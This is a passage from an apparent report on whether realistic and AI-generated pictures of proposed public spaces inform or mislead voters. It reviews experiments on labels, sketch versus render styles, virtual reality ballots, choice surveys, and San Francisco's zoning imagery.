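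Experiments give mixed results on whether labeling material weakens its effect on people. *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found that labels made people less likely to believe social media posts. Persuasion seems harder to reduce. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The arguments changed people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though most people believed the labels.

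That study used text, but a warning may not cancel the effect of video either. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many people who had been warned that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt.

None of these three experiments tested pictures of unbuilt places, where a label reveals even less because everyone already knows that the garden doesn't exist. Voters can't see how the council chose the details that the proposal left open, and a "Made with AI" label wouldn't tell them, since it would be equally true of a sunny picture and a cloudy one. A note saying that the proposal doesn't specify the age of the trees, and that the council chose this picture from two hundred, would tell voters considerably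 more.

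## The case against a single realistic picture of each option

Voters see the picture of the garden in June before they read the note saying that the council chose it from two hundred. Some critics would therefore rather change the picture than add a note. One group wants rough drawings or no pictures, because a realistic picture can make a proposal look more settled than it is. Another group accepts realistic pictures but thinks no single one can be neutral, because people disagree too much about what makes a place good. These critics would print several pictures of each option and let people argue over them.

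### The appeal of a rough drawing

Architects traditionally sketch ideas that are still changing, and a loose pencil line shows a client that a wall's position is not yet fixed. *Sketching Techniques in Virtual Reality* (Stahre, van Raalte and Heldal, 2008) looks for ways to keep this advantage in computer models. It suggests that photorealism can mislead people about how finished a plan is, whereas a sketch can include parts that are not fully thought through and emphasise the parts that matter at that stage. It also cites a warning that realistic pictures can limit creative thinking by fixing a design's appearance too early.

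Realism can also draw attention to the wrong things. If the town's leaflet shows green benches and brick paths, residents may spend a public meeting debating the bricks, although the council hasn't chosen any and the vote is only on what the square is for. Stahre and colleagues cite another researcher's warning that showing such details early can misguide people, because nobody will decide on them until later.

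Another reason for competition juries to be wary of beautiful drawings is that people who draw well don't necessarily design well. *The effect of sketch and render quality and design experience* (Detchprohm, Schauer and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found no correlation between designers' sketching skill and the value of their designs. A competition could keep drawing skill out of the decision by asking every entrant for a plain white model at the same scale. Such a model would show how large a library would be and how it would sit among its neighbours, without the sunshine and happy readers that a drawing can add. It would be much less useful for the town square, because a lawn and a car park look similar in white plaster.

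Stahre and colleagues tested seven visual styles with 20 architects and engineers across Sweden who used 3D computer models at work. Each participant could switch a model of houses, roads and countryside between the styles, which included photorealistic surfaces, flat colour, black outlines and a hand-drawn look. Participants wanted more sketch-like styles for early design work, but also plenty of detail and a good sense of space. They were professionals judging a tool for their own use, so voters who can't read a plan may need something different. One of the researchers also worked for the company that made the software.

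### Rough drawings have a pull of their own

A convenor who replaces polished pictures with rough sketches can still sway the group, because a rough style can be attractive too. Stahre and colleagues describe several experiments in which people compared two kinds of picture of the same building. One had the hard, straight edges of a conventional computer drawing, and the other had wobbly lines that looked hand-drawn. Both contained the same information, but people rated the wobbly version as more stimulating and interesting.

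Detchprohm and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Macomber and Yang used eight drawings of each of three objects, ranging from hand sketches to computer models. People preferred clean, realistic hand drawings to both the rougher sketches and the computer models. All eight drawings of an object came from the same image, so people were responding to the style, not the design.

Detchprohm and colleagues then tested, with 70 undergraduate and 21 graduate engineering students in the United States, whether the quality of a drawing also changes how well people think a product works. An artist drew twelve real products (four coffee makers, four clothes washers and four pairs of scissors) at four levels of sketch and four levels of shaded drawing. For each question, students had about 12 seconds to rank four rival products, each drawn at a different level. The researchers rotated the levels,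 so the French press, for example, was the roughest drawing for some students and the most finished for others. For questions about function, they compared the students' rankings with product specifications and customers' ratings.

Overall, the quality of a drawing had no statistically significant correlation with its ranking (−0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). The students' rankings on function correlated modestly with the product data (0.20), and graduate students did better (0.25) than undergraduates (0.18). So the students could tell something about how well a product worked from drawings of varying quality.

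The quality of the drawing could still have had an effect. A correlation of this kind measures a steady rise or fall, and if a middle level does best, the rise before it and the fall after it can cancel out. The results roughly fit that pattern. On questions about function, students ranked products at the second-roughest level best, ahead of both more finished levels, in the sketches and in the shaded drawings. On questions about which product they liked, the two middle levels did best, although many of those differences were too small to be reliable. A slightly rough drawing may therefore make the product seem better.

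The students worked alone and ranked quickly for about 40 minutes, which is not how a council or a jury decides. Even the most polished drawings were grey marker renderings, rougher than the photorealistic images that AI generators make, so the experiment can't show how a sketch would fare against one of those images.

Even a plan drawn from above, which is far from a realistic picture, can change what people choose. In 2026 Lobriza-Kalt, Gürçınar and colleagues, in *Towards evaluating the effects of visualization and task types*, asked 40 people, mostly students, to vote between two designs for a park in an invented city. Each person saw both designs as flat plans and as 3D views from above and to one side. The votes split evenly when people saw the plans, but 75 per cent chose the second design when they saw the 3D views.

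Participants' comments suggest a reason. When they looked at the plans, they reasoned about distances, such as how close the kiosk was to the football pitch. In the 3D views they noticed that the trees gave shade. Both versions had the same number of trees, but the researchers had turned off shadows in the plans. People judged distance better from the plans, though. When they estimated the walking distance between two points, 80 per cent of their estimates from plans were less than 11 metres out, compared with 30 per cent from the drone-like views and 20 per cent from views at eye level.

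The display didn't always matter this much. In another task, people chose a site for a skyscraper. In one neighbourhood, where an available site was already among tall buildings, only 10 per cent changed their choice when the display changed. In a second neighbourhood, where the best site was less obvious, 42.5 per cent did.

Lobriza-Kalt and colleagues compared flat drawings with 3D ones rather than rough drawings with polished ones, and neither park was the correct choice. But their results suggest that a town can't get a neutral vote just by leaving out realistic pictures, because people who see only a plan will give more weight to the features that plans show well.

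### Equal finish matters more than low finish

These studies support drawing every option in the same style more strongly than they support drawing them all roughly. If voters saw a pencil sketch of the garden beside a photograph of the car park, they would be comparing styles as well as uses of the square, and nobody could predict which option would gain. If the council wants sketches, it should sketch the car park too, even though anyone can go and look at it. A shared style may still favour one option, since soft pencil probably flatters lawns more than tarmac.

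Drawing every option with equal finish also conflicts with one of the main reasons for sketching, which is to show what is still undecided. Some designers would use firm lines for what a proposal settles and loose ones for what it leaves open. The market proposal specifies thirty stalls and full paving, while the garden proposal says little about where its lawns and trees would go, so the market would look crisp and the garden vague. Some voters would correctly understand that the garden's details were still open, but others might conclude that the council had not thought it through. The council could avoid this by settling about as much detail for each option before anyone starts drawing, but it would then be paying for design work on two proposals that the town will reject.

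### Why one standard will not suit everyone

Leaving details such as the colour of the benches out of a sketch doesn't settle what kind of place people want. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) is about AI systems that score streets or generate pictures of public space for city governments. Mushkani, who also worked on the Montréal design workshops, argues that a city can't judge such systems against a single standard as if everyone shared it, because people disagree about whether a place is safe and whether they belong there.

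This disagreement affects, for example, how a picture shows safety. Mushkani reports that asking an image model for a safe place can produce pictures with police or security guards. An officer at the gate may make the garden look safer to some residents and less welcoming to others, especially those whom the police stop more often. Leaving the officer out is also a choice, because the garden proposal doesn't mention policing and is depicted faithfully either way. The council couldn't use rules about lenses or tree height to decide which picture to print.

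Some of Mushkani's evidence comes from a study of real streets in Montréal. In interviews, 28 residents gave more than 600 descriptions of what makes a street inclusive or exclusionary, which the researchers grouped into accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve people then rated photographs of streets, first alone and then in small groups. Ratings for practicality and aesthetics were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people were about as likely to find an ugly street practical as an attractive one. A council that prints the most attractive picture of each option therefore tells voters little about how well the place would work.

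Mushkani also reports that different groups rated the same photographs differently, but gives no figures for the differences. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, found more agreement about some visible features of streets than about inclusivity. In a separate workshop, residents made 2,100 comparisons between pairs of AI-generated images and declined to pick a winner in just over half of them.

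Twelve people can't represent all the groups in a city, so this is modest evidence. But they disagreed about what they saw in photographs of real streets, where nobody had invented the details, so even an accurate picture can affect people differently. That doesn't make every picture equally biased. Two residents who disagree about whether a police officer is reassuring can still agree on how many stalls the market would have.

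### Mushkani's rules for cities

Mushkani's proposals build on this difference between facts that people can check and qualities they dispute. Each city would keep a *value register*, a record of the criteria it uses to judge public space, and mark each criterion as measurable by an agreed method, contested, or impossible to show in images. In the town, the council could measure the width of the paths but would have to list the garden's feeling of safety as contested. It would mark harassment as something that images can't settle, because harassment seldom shows up in a picture.

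A standing panel of residents, which Mushkani calls a *deliberative cell*, would update the register and record the disagreements that remained after discussion. It could also recommend that the city pause an AI system or go back to an earlier version. Residents could start a review by complaining, and contracts would let the city audit the suppliers' systems.

Under the rules for AI-generated pictures, a city could use them to explore early ideas, explain alternative designs and support organised discussion, as long as it labelled them as synthetic. It could not present them as evidence of public support, use them instead of involving residents in the design, or rely on them for an important safety decision without independent evidence. Staff would also check the pictures for police used as shorthand for safety, prominent surveillance cameras, a single person added as a token of diversity,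 and groups that are missing or stereotyped.

Mushkani illustrates the rules with an invented project to redesign a main road. The project team publishes the prompts it used to generate its pictures and reports how often people could not choose between the pictures. If that happens often for some kind of picture, the team tries site visits or discussions without images. The team must also stop using the pictures if anyone starts treating them as proof that the public supports the project.

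This would be a lot of administration for one leaflet about a town square, but a large city that uses AI pictures every month might find it worthwhile. Mushkani acknowledges that the scheme depends on cities giving residents real authority and paying for the work, and that a city could follow every procedure without responding to what residents say.

The argument suggests showing several pictures of each option, though Mushkani does not ask for this. If the council can't find one neutral picture of the garden, it could print two or three from residents with different concerns. One might show the garden full of children, and another might show it as someone walking home alone on a winter evening would see it.

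### San Francisco's competing pictures

A 2025 dispute in San Francisco suggests what happens when people on all sides make their own pictures. It concerned Mayor Daniel Lurie's "family zoning" plan, which would allow taller or denser housing in some areas. SFist's *SF Elected Officials Get an Earful Over Lurie's Rezoning Plans* (2025) reports that critics and supporters each warned that the other side would turn the city into Miami Beach, where high-rises line the shore.

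*People can’t stop AI-generating visions of San Francisco housing* (Pho, 2026) describes how, by the following summer, supporters and opponents of new housing were trading AI images on social media. One image showed the Marina, a waterfront neighbourhood, redone as Miami. Another showed a huge apartment complex beside Golden Gate Park. Pho calls the posts "occasionally serious" and says most were meant to provoke. Mark Hogan, a San Francisco architect, told Pho that most of the images "don't reflect what's feasible, financially or structurally."

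Pho writes that some people posted such pictures of denser neighbourhoods to support new housing, while others posted them to mock its supporters.

The images are a poor test of rival pictures in a formal decision, because people were mostly trying to annoy or amuse each other. The images may not have changed many minds either. In Mission Local's *Uncanny ads and partisan chatbots* (2026), Daniel Anderson, a progressive political consultant, doubted that an opposing group's AI videos would persuade anyone, but he had an obvious reason to belittle its campaign.

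More careful pictures of the zoning plan also differ from one another. The plan limits how tall new buildings may be, but it doesn't determine which owners will build or when. SF Planning's *Family Zoning Plan Development Visualizations* shows buildings with heights marked at up to 140 feet, and a label states that the pictures "do not reflect actual development proposals". The City of San Francisco's *FAQ on Family Zoning Plan* uses small red arrows to mark how high new buildings could rise in the views from a park and from Coit Tower, a local landmark. It then tells residents that the effect on these views would be "extremely minimal". A convenor that wants to be neutral should let residents judge the effect for themselves from a good picture.

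In *Future Cityscapes*, Foster, Hankin and colleagues (2025) tried to show how much building was likely within ten years. They started with an economic model that estimates each plot's chance of redevelopment from past building and factors such as zoning and public transport, then adjusted it to match the city's forecast. A simulation picked which plots would change each year. The team gave every new building a random height between 70 and 100 per cent of the legal limit and placed it in Google Earth, so that viewers could compare the city now with the city in 2036. Only one new building is visible in the view from Francisco Park.

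The simulation relies on chance, so running it again could put buildings in different places. Munsing, Hankin and colleagues say they tried not to pick flattering results or camera positions, and warn that the new buildings probably look too bulky. But their slides presenting the tool list two of the five team members as housing activists and advertise that the planner controls which views it shows. The project's main advantage is that the team explains its method step by step, so an opponent who thinks the forecast is too low can change it and make a rival picture. Nobody can check the assumptions behind a picture that makes the Marina look like Miami.

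A picture of every plot built to its legal limit and a picture of what is likely to be built in ten years could both be faithful to the plan. Voters would learn something from seeing them side by side, as long as the captions explained the difference.

### What rival pictures need in common

Rival pictures help voters when they differ on things a proposal leaves open, but confuse them when they differ on facts. The council in the invented town could prevent some of this confusion by giving every side the same measured model of the square, a list of what each proposal settles, and one forecast of visitors and traffic. The garden's supporters could then show it in June and its opponents in February, but both would have to show lawns of the same size.

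Giving the sides equal resources is harder, because one group may be able to afford a professional while another has only a free image generator. The council could offer each side the same designer for the same number of hours, and the same space in the leaflet.

The council would still have to decide who counts as a side. Market traders may have an association and the garden's supporters may have a residents' group, but the people who use the car park have probably never met, so the council would have to find someone to speak for them or commission their pictures itself. With three pictures of each option, the leaflet would also have nine pictures, and a voter who only glances at it may remember just the most striking one.

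## Do realistic depictions change how people vote?

The choice of pictures for a council's leaflet matters little unless they change how people vote. In surveys, realistic pictures usually raise support for a proposal, but there is much less evidence from real votes. To get it, a council would have to send pictures to some randomly chosen voters and only words to the others, which would be hard to defend if the result was close. Researchers have mostly used invented proposals instead.

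### What realism added to a transport bill

Dubey and colleagues compared words, simple pictures and realistic pictures in two online studies with 3,129 Americans. Their invented transport bill proposed more investment in public transport, better sidewalks, and dedicated bus and bike lanes on major roads. The bill would have cost $500 billion and replaced half of all car lanes in the United States, according to CarSifu's *AI images boost support for sustainable transportation*.

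After reading each part, participants saw a photograph of a well-known street, such as the I-35 highway in Austin, Texas, and then an "after" screen. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the result as a short written description, a simple cartoon, or a realistic picture of the same street made by inpainting with DALL-E 2. Everyone then rated their support for the bill from 1 to 10 and said whether they would sign a petition for it. The first study took about two minutes, and the researchers analysed answers from 1,486 people.

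| "After" screen | Average support | Average support among Republicans | Republicans willing to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 5.4 | 3.7 | 17.6% |
| Cartoon | 6.0 | 3.5 | 16.7% |
| AI picture | 6.4 | 4.8 | 32.5% |

Compared with words, the AI pictures raised average support by 1.0 point and the cartoons raised it by 0.6, which leaves 0.4 points for photorealism. That difference is small, given that individual answers typically fell about three points from the average. It's also less certain than the full one-point gain. If realism made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 times in 100.

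Among the 257 Republicans, the cartoons had no effect, while the AI pictures raised support by 1.1 points over words and almost doubled the share who said they would sign the petition. The numbers are small, however. About 27 of the 83 Republicans who saw AI pictures were willing to sign, compared with 18 of the 102 who read words. Average support among those who saw AI pictures was 4.8, still below the middle of the scale, so the pictures made Republicans less opposed to the bill without persuading most of them to support it. Democrats and independents showed a similar pattern with smaller differences.

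Dubey and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,600 people and new pictures made with Stable Diffusion. This time they registered their analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder for researchers to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. The AI pictures again raised support across all participants. Republicans followed a similar pattern, but some of the differences were too small to rule out chance, so the evidence for a gain among them is weaker.

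### What the AI pictures were competing with

The people who read words got very little detail. CarSifu describes a slide with words such as "greener" and "bikeable", and the cartoon version added rough drawings of trains and trees. The AI pictures showed what the lanes, trees and sidewalks might look like on a particular street. The slide had too little detail to be a proper text baseline, and a good paragraph might have produced part of the one-point gain.

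The pictures also left out the bill's cost and what driving would be like with half as many lanes. People with a cause helped make them, too. The prompts for the first set came from Better Streets AI, a project that redraws real streets with fewer cars, and Rethink35, a group campaigning against the expansion of I-35, commented on the second set. The experiment can still be a fair test of persuasion, but its result is about attractive pictures of benefits. A picture of the same street in the rain, with a long queue of cars, might have lowered support.

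Realism may not explain the whole 0.4-point difference between the cartoons and the AI pictures. In *Visualizing greener cities*, a commentary on the experiment, Metze and Rojas-Padilla (2024) ask whether the difference came from the pictures' colours, composition, people, realism or story. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that the images differed in many ways, but they checked colourfulness and found it similar in the cartoons and AI pictures. To isolate realism, researchers would have to show the same street with the same trees and people twice, once as a sketch and once as a photograph.

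Participants didn't know that AI had made the pictures. Telling them might have changed little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, labels didn't make written arguments less persuasive, although older participants reacted somewhat worse to a message labelled as AI-written than to one labelled as human-written. Labels could matter more for pictures of streets, because a viewer who knows that a model invented the trees may doubt that the city would plant them.

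The bigger limitation is that a change in someone's support rating may not change their vote. A person who moves from 2 to 4 on a ten-point scale still opposes the bill and would presumably still vote against it.

### A street that almost everyone approved

In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) asked 200 participants to vote yes or no on a proposal to add bike lanes, benches and greenery to a street and remove parking spaces. The participants played citizens of an invented city, which the researchers built from a drone scan of central Lausanne, Switzerland. The proposal was based on a real plan for another street in Lausanne.

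Of these participants, 101 read text and saw still images of the street before and after the change. The other 99 watched 360-degree video with a narrator and sound that seemed to come from different directions. The narrator led viewers to six places along the street and connected the facts to things they could see, an old memory technique called the method of loci. In the part about traffic, viewers heard the engine noise change as the narrator described the new bike lane and lower speed limit. The experiment therefore compares a package of techniques with an ordinary council web page. It can't measure what pictures add to words, because both groups saw pictures.

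The video helped people remember. When participants wrote down what they could recall, video viewers wrote about 22 words on average and text readers about 16. Video viewers also got more of the numbers right. In the part about trees, text readers mentioned the lost parking more often, while video viewers focused on environmental benefits. That difference could have affected the result if the vote had been close.

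The project won approval from 97 per cent of video viewers and 95 per cent of the others, or 96 people in each group. Even if the video had persuaded every doubter, approval could have risen by only five points. Before voting, participants also talked to two AI chatbots, one for facts and one for reflection, which may have reduced the video's effect.

Other measures did differ. When participants wrote comments to the city after voting, 68 per cent of video viewers included something positive, compared with 53 per cent of the others. Of the five kinds of comment compared, only this one showed a clear difference. Chance alone would produce a gap that large 4 per cent of the time, so one such result among five comparisons is not very surprising. The result was stronger in conversations with the reflective chatbot, where 63 per cent of video viewers and 44 per cent of the others named someone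 who would benefit from the new street, such as strangers sharing fruit from its trees.

Most participants also voted without asking what the project would cost. The researchers modelled their material on the city's real consultation documents, which gave neither the cost nor the construction time. The factual chatbot had both figures, but only 36 per cent of participants asked about the cost and 15 per cent asked how long the work would take. A more vivid video of the same six topics would not have filled this gap.

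The near-unanimous approval is weak evidence of how Lausanne would vote. The participants were paid online workers from outside Switzerland, nearly two-thirds of them in Britain, and none would lose a parking space. Newspaper readers had been mostly hostile to the real project in online comments. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that the design of comment sections explains part of this contrast. A simpler explanation is that some of the commenters would be affected by the project.

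### A closer vote, with arguments against

*Virtual Reality as a Tool for Political Decision-Making?* (2022), an earlier Swiss experiment, avoided the problem of near-universal approval by using a proposal that split opinion almost evenly. The researchers first tested 24 invented or recycled ballot proposals on 456 people, then chose a plan to spend public money on a Hyperloop, an ultrafast transport system that runs through tubes.

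They then asked 179 other people, nearly all students in Zurich, to read a short summary in the style of the official Swiss voting booklet and divide 100 points between yes and no. Next, each person received arguments either for or against the Hyperloop, as a longer text or a virtual reality ride from Zurich to Geneva, and divided the 100 points again.

After the summary, the text and headset groups gave yes almost the same average number of points (51 and 52). After the longer material, the text group's average fell to 45 and the headset group's rose to 61. Readers' support depended on which case they read. Those who read the case against gave yes an average of 37 points, which implies about 53 for those who read the case in favour. People in the headset group gave yes an average of 65 points after the favourable ride and 58 after the critical one, a difference small enough to be chance.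 Even after the critical ride, support was higher than the headset group's starting average of 52.

This happened partly because the researchers could not turn the arguments against the Hyperloop into a convincing experience. The text could explain that the technology was immature and that rural areas might lose out. The headset version presented the case against with a campaign poster, a newspaper headline about taxes, a warning about a missing internet connection and a sickness bag in the seat pocket. For ethical reasons, the researchers ruled out showing a crash, so every passenger had a smooth ride and arrived safely at a working Hyperloop station in Geneva. In later interviews, readers could tell that their text was one-sided, but few headset users noticed any slant.

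A council that asks for a depiction of the disadvantages of a garden in the town square may likewise get one that shows a pleasant garden with a small sign about maintenance costs.

The Hyperloop result may exaggerate the effect of an ordinary picture. Most people in the headset groups had hardly used virtual reality before, and excitement about the technology may have increased their support for the proposal. They could also divide their points instead of casting a normal vote. The graphics were deliberately plain, so photographic realism can't explain the gain.

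### The park ballot in The Hague

The choices in these experiments had no consequences, unlike a vote on redesigning a park in The Hague. *Using Virtual Reality to Increase Civic Participation in Designing Public Spaces* (van Leeuwen, Hermans and colleagues, 2018) describes how the city worked with residents on three designs and then let the neighbourhood choose one. People could look at realistic 360-degree renderings through headsets or on phones, tablets and computers, and some looked at flat plans on paper.

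People who used headsets felt more engaged in the decision than people who used a computer at home or looked at paper plans. Hausladen and colleagues, who review the project, report that viewers also recalled more of the design with immersive displays, but not more accurately. They also report that the displays didn't make viewers more confident in their decision or change the outcome of the ballot, in which 1,302 residents voted.

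Pictures may still affect votes despite this result, because the ballot mainly compared different ways of looking at the same renderings. If one design had been shown in better light or with more people enjoying themselves, voters would have seen that advantage on a phone as well as in a headset. The comparison with paper plans is more useful, but people who vote at home may differ from people who stop to try on a headset. The city also had a team on hand to help people vote, and van Leeuwen and colleagues say its presence encouraged residents to take part. Some of the engagement may have come from talking to the team.

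Judging by the ballot, a convenor whose town already has good renderings probably doesn't need headsets to help people choose between them.

*Virtual Horizons*, by the design firm Design Workshop, describes a proposal to redesign a plaza for $1.8 million, more than twice the cost of replacing the existing one. The plan needed approval from an owners' association with more than 400 members. At the annual meeting, the firm set up a headset that let owners see the new plaza, including the view from their own balconies, and 94 per cent of the owners voted yes. This was a real vote about the owners' own money, which makes it more interesting than another survey. But the firm was promoting its work, and without a second group of owners who saw only drawings, nobody can tell whether the headset changed the result or the owners just wanted a better plaza.

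### Words against pictures when options have a price

Economists can use a *choice experiment* to compare how words and pictures affect people's choices between several options. In the survey, people repeatedly choose between invented packages with different features and prices. One question might offer a garden with twenty trees for £10 a year in extra tax, a garden with five trees for £4, or the existing car park for nothing. From thousands of choices, economists can estimate how much people would pay for each feature. To test the effect of pictures, they give some people an illustrated survey and others the same survey in words.

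Pictures often raise the amount people say they would pay. In *Does presentation matter?*, Netusil, Dissanayake and colleagues asked residents of Portland, Oregon, about a programme to put plants on roofs. People who took the illustrated survey were willing to pay significantly more for the programme than people who took the text version.

Pictures can also change which features people care about. Ready, Echols and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Visual Representations Influence Survey Responses?*, studied landscapes designed to manage rainwater and other environmental problems. When people saw pictures and text together, they preferred visually prominent features more strongly than when they saw either alone, and they were less likely to ignore a feature completely. So an illustrated leaflet might get voters to consider more of what the garden offers, while still giving the trees an advantage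 over invisible benefits such as lower flood risk.

In *The effects of presentation formats in choice experiments*, researchers asked 894 heads of households in South Africa about water-saving technologies, using text, visuals or both. More features had a statistically significant influence on people's choices with visuals alone than with either of the other formats. People may have understood the features better, or the drawings may have made some of them hard to overlook. The number of significant results doesn't show which explanation is right.

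Video and still images can shift people's preferences in opposite directions. In a survey about the future of an ageing dam, still images raised the amount people would pay for every change to the dam, compared with leaving it as it was. Video lowered the amount for most of the changes and altered their ranking. Still images would therefore have helped a supporter of change, while an opponent might have preferred video.

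Pictures may affect people differently from words partly because they include details that nobody meant to test. Researchers who compared written descriptions of homes with photographs and drawings suspected that such details explained some of their results. For example, someone might turn down a house because of the curtains in the photograph, without really judging the house. This is the same problem as with the garden, on a smaller scale.

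These surveys are closer to the town's decision than a single support rating is, because people choose between options and have to consider a price. However, they usually pay nothing whatever they choose, so they may accept an extra £10 of tax for a pretty roof garden more readily than if they really had to pay it.

### Do pictures persuade outside a survey?

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues gave more than 7,600 Americans political messages as videos or detailed transcripts. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video, but video had a much smaller advantage in changing their attitudes. Most of the clips showed people making arguments, so they differ from a video that takes viewers through an unbuilt park.

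Strong feelings do not necessarily change opinions either. *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text* (2026) kept the same data graphic and changed the text around it. The text strongly affected people's emotions but had no direct effect on their views about gun control. However, people whose feelings became more negative tended to become more supportive of gun control, so there may be an indirect effect. People also saw the version about a specific event as more favourable to gun control. A caption may therefore change what voters think a council wants, even if the picture stays the same.

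Two experiments with AI-written persuasion show how hard it is to predict behaviour from a survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, but that results for attitudes may be a poor guide to what people do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a much longer campaign had little effect. Neither experiment tested pictures, but they are a reason to be careful about assuming that the Republicans who told Dubey and colleagues they would sign a petition would have done so, because the researchers never gave them one to sign.

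A vote about a town square may be easier to influence than a vote about gun control, because most people already have an opinion on guns and have heard the arguments many times. Few have an opinion on whether their square should contain thirty stalls or twenty trees, and the leaflet may be the only thing they read about it. But pictures may have little effect on residents who use the car park every day, since they know what they would lose.

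### Why a picture might change a vote

Supporters' preferred explanation is that depictions help people imagine an outcome. In the second study by Dubey and colleagues, people rated how well the material helped them imagine the bill's results. AI pictures scored 8.4 out of 10, words 7.0 and cartoons 6.6. People who saw AI pictures also expected the bill to improve their lives more (6.0, compared with 5.2 for words and 5.4 for cartoons). One student who had ridden the virtual Hyperloop said "it just felt like I was on a fast train".

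Easier imagining probably isn't the whole explanation. Cartoons raised support by 0.6 points over words in the first study, yet in the second they scored lowest for helping people imagine the result. Dubey and colleagues also measured imagination after people had given their opinion of the bill. People who already liked the bill might have rated the pictures more generously, so their support might explain the high imagination score rather than result from easier imagining.

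A second explanation is *vividness*. Vivid information is concrete and lively, and it holds attention or stirs emotion. *Virtual Reality as a Tool for Political Decision-Making?* describes a scale of vividness with real experience at the top, then moving images with sound, and abstract analysis and statistics at the bottom. *Stalking the elusive "vividness" effect*, a 1982 review by the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson, found surprisingly little evidence that more vivid information is more persuasive. Many of the experiments it covered had found no difference between vivid and dull versions of the same message.

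Taylor and Thompson thought vividness might matter more when vivid and dull information compete for a person's attention. Many experiments had avoided this competition by giving each person only one version. But the two do compete in a leaflet that has a picture of a sunny garden above small print about the annual maintenance bill. They also competed in the Hyperloop ride, where the train was much more interesting than the sickness bag. If Taylor and Thompson are right, a convenor should worry less about how vivid the pictures are overall and more about whether one option, or one side of the argument, gets all the vivid material.

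Photographs can also make a claim feel true without providing any evidence for it. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed people the names of celebrities, each with a claim that the celebrity was alive or dead. People were more likely to believe the claim when they also saw a photograph of the celebrity, even if the claim was that the celebrity was dead. Perhaps the photograph helped people think of related things, and they mistook that ease for a sign of truth. Similarly, a picture of a busy market might make people more likely to believe that a proposed market will attract visitors, even though an artist or an AI model added the visitors to the picture.

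That mechanism doesn't fit the Hyperloop experiment perfectly. If pictures strengthen whatever claim comes with them, the critical ride should have made the criticisms more believable. *Virtual Reality as a Tool for Political Decision-Making?* instead proposes that pictures have an "affirmative power". A picture can't easily express the doubt that a train might never work, as text can, because it has to show either a train or no train. After people had sat in a working Hyperloop, a poster saying that the technology was immature contradicted what they had just experienced. A depiction of any proposal has some of this advantage, because it shows the proposal as already funded and built.

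The last explanation is that people give more weight to features they find easy to judge. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, while the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one that looked new, because a torn cover is easy to judge but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, because they could compare the numbers.

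Voters can judge trees and sunshine at a glance, like the dictionary's cover, but may have no idea whether £40,000 a year is a lot to spend on maintaining a garden. Pictures of all three options make their appearance even easier to compare but don't make the cost easier to judge. The council could help by printing the yearly costs of the garden, the market and the car park side by side, in type large enough to stand out next to the pictures.

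## When depictions change opinions, do they inform or mislead?

If the council prints the yearly costs in large type and most voters still choose the garden because it looks nicer, the pictures haven't necessarily misled anyone. Residents will walk past the square for decades, so its appearance is part of what they are voting on. A picture showing that twenty trees would hide the back of a supermarket gives voters useful information, if the trees really would hide it.

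Whether a picture informed or misled people depends on what they were responding to and whether they would get that if the option won.

### Do people really care how a building looks?

Researchers who study housing in the United States have often doubted that people are sincere when they object to how a new apartment building looks. The complaint could be a polite cover for worries about property values, crowded schools or the people who would move in. Pietrzak and Mendelberg (2025), in *Political Architecture*, tested this by changing the street around a building but not the building itself.

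The researchers ran two surveys of adults in the 30 largest American metropolitan areas. Most of the analysis combined the two and covered 1,252 people. Each person rated eight proposed apartment buildings, which had two, four, five or ten storeys and were either traditional, with brick and ornament, or modern, with panels and glass. The researchers randomly assigned some people to see each one on a street of older buildings and others to see it by itself. The text about parking, rents and the developer's taxes stayed the same. A ten-storey building would therefore bring as many new residents whether or not the picture showed the buildings around it.

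On a scale from 0 to 100, a building that matched its street in both height and style scored 4.3 points higher than the same building shown alone. A building that matched in neither scored 4.2 points lower, and matching in only one made no clear difference. The 8.5-point gap is modest, about a third of a step on the five-step scale people used, but it was enough to reverse a preference for shorter buildings. People who saw the buildings alone liked them less the taller they were, while people who saw the streets preferred a five-storey building that matched its neighbours' height to a four-storey one that didn't.

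Homeowners and renters reacted about equally, which makes it less likely that concern about property values explains their reactions. Money didn't remove the effect either. In the second survey, people chose between a five-storey traditional building that matched its street and a ten-storey modern one that didn't. When the researchers said that the modern building would come with $500,000 for the community, support for the traditional one fell by 18 points among people who could see the street, but 58 per cent of them still chose it, or 51 per cent after the researchers weighted the sample.

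These results suggest that a plainer picture is not always more neutral. A developer with an out-of-scale tower could gain about four points by cropping out the houses next door, even though every detail left in the picture would be correct. The crop might also discourage opponents from taking part. People who saw a badly matched building on its street were 7 percentage points more likely to say they would attend a meeting or write to an official than people who saw the building alone. Among frequent local voters, the difference was 13 points. Here the fuller picture changed opinions by giving people accurate information about what the building would stand next to.

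Pietrzak and Mendelberg used only traditional streets, so their results can't show whether people would object as much to a brick building among glass ones. They also point out that a sincere taste for buildings that fit in can do harm by protecting low-density neighbourhoods and making housing scarcer. That is a reason not to give the taste much weight in housing policy, but it doesn't make the pictures misleading.

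### An ugly picture or an ugly proposal

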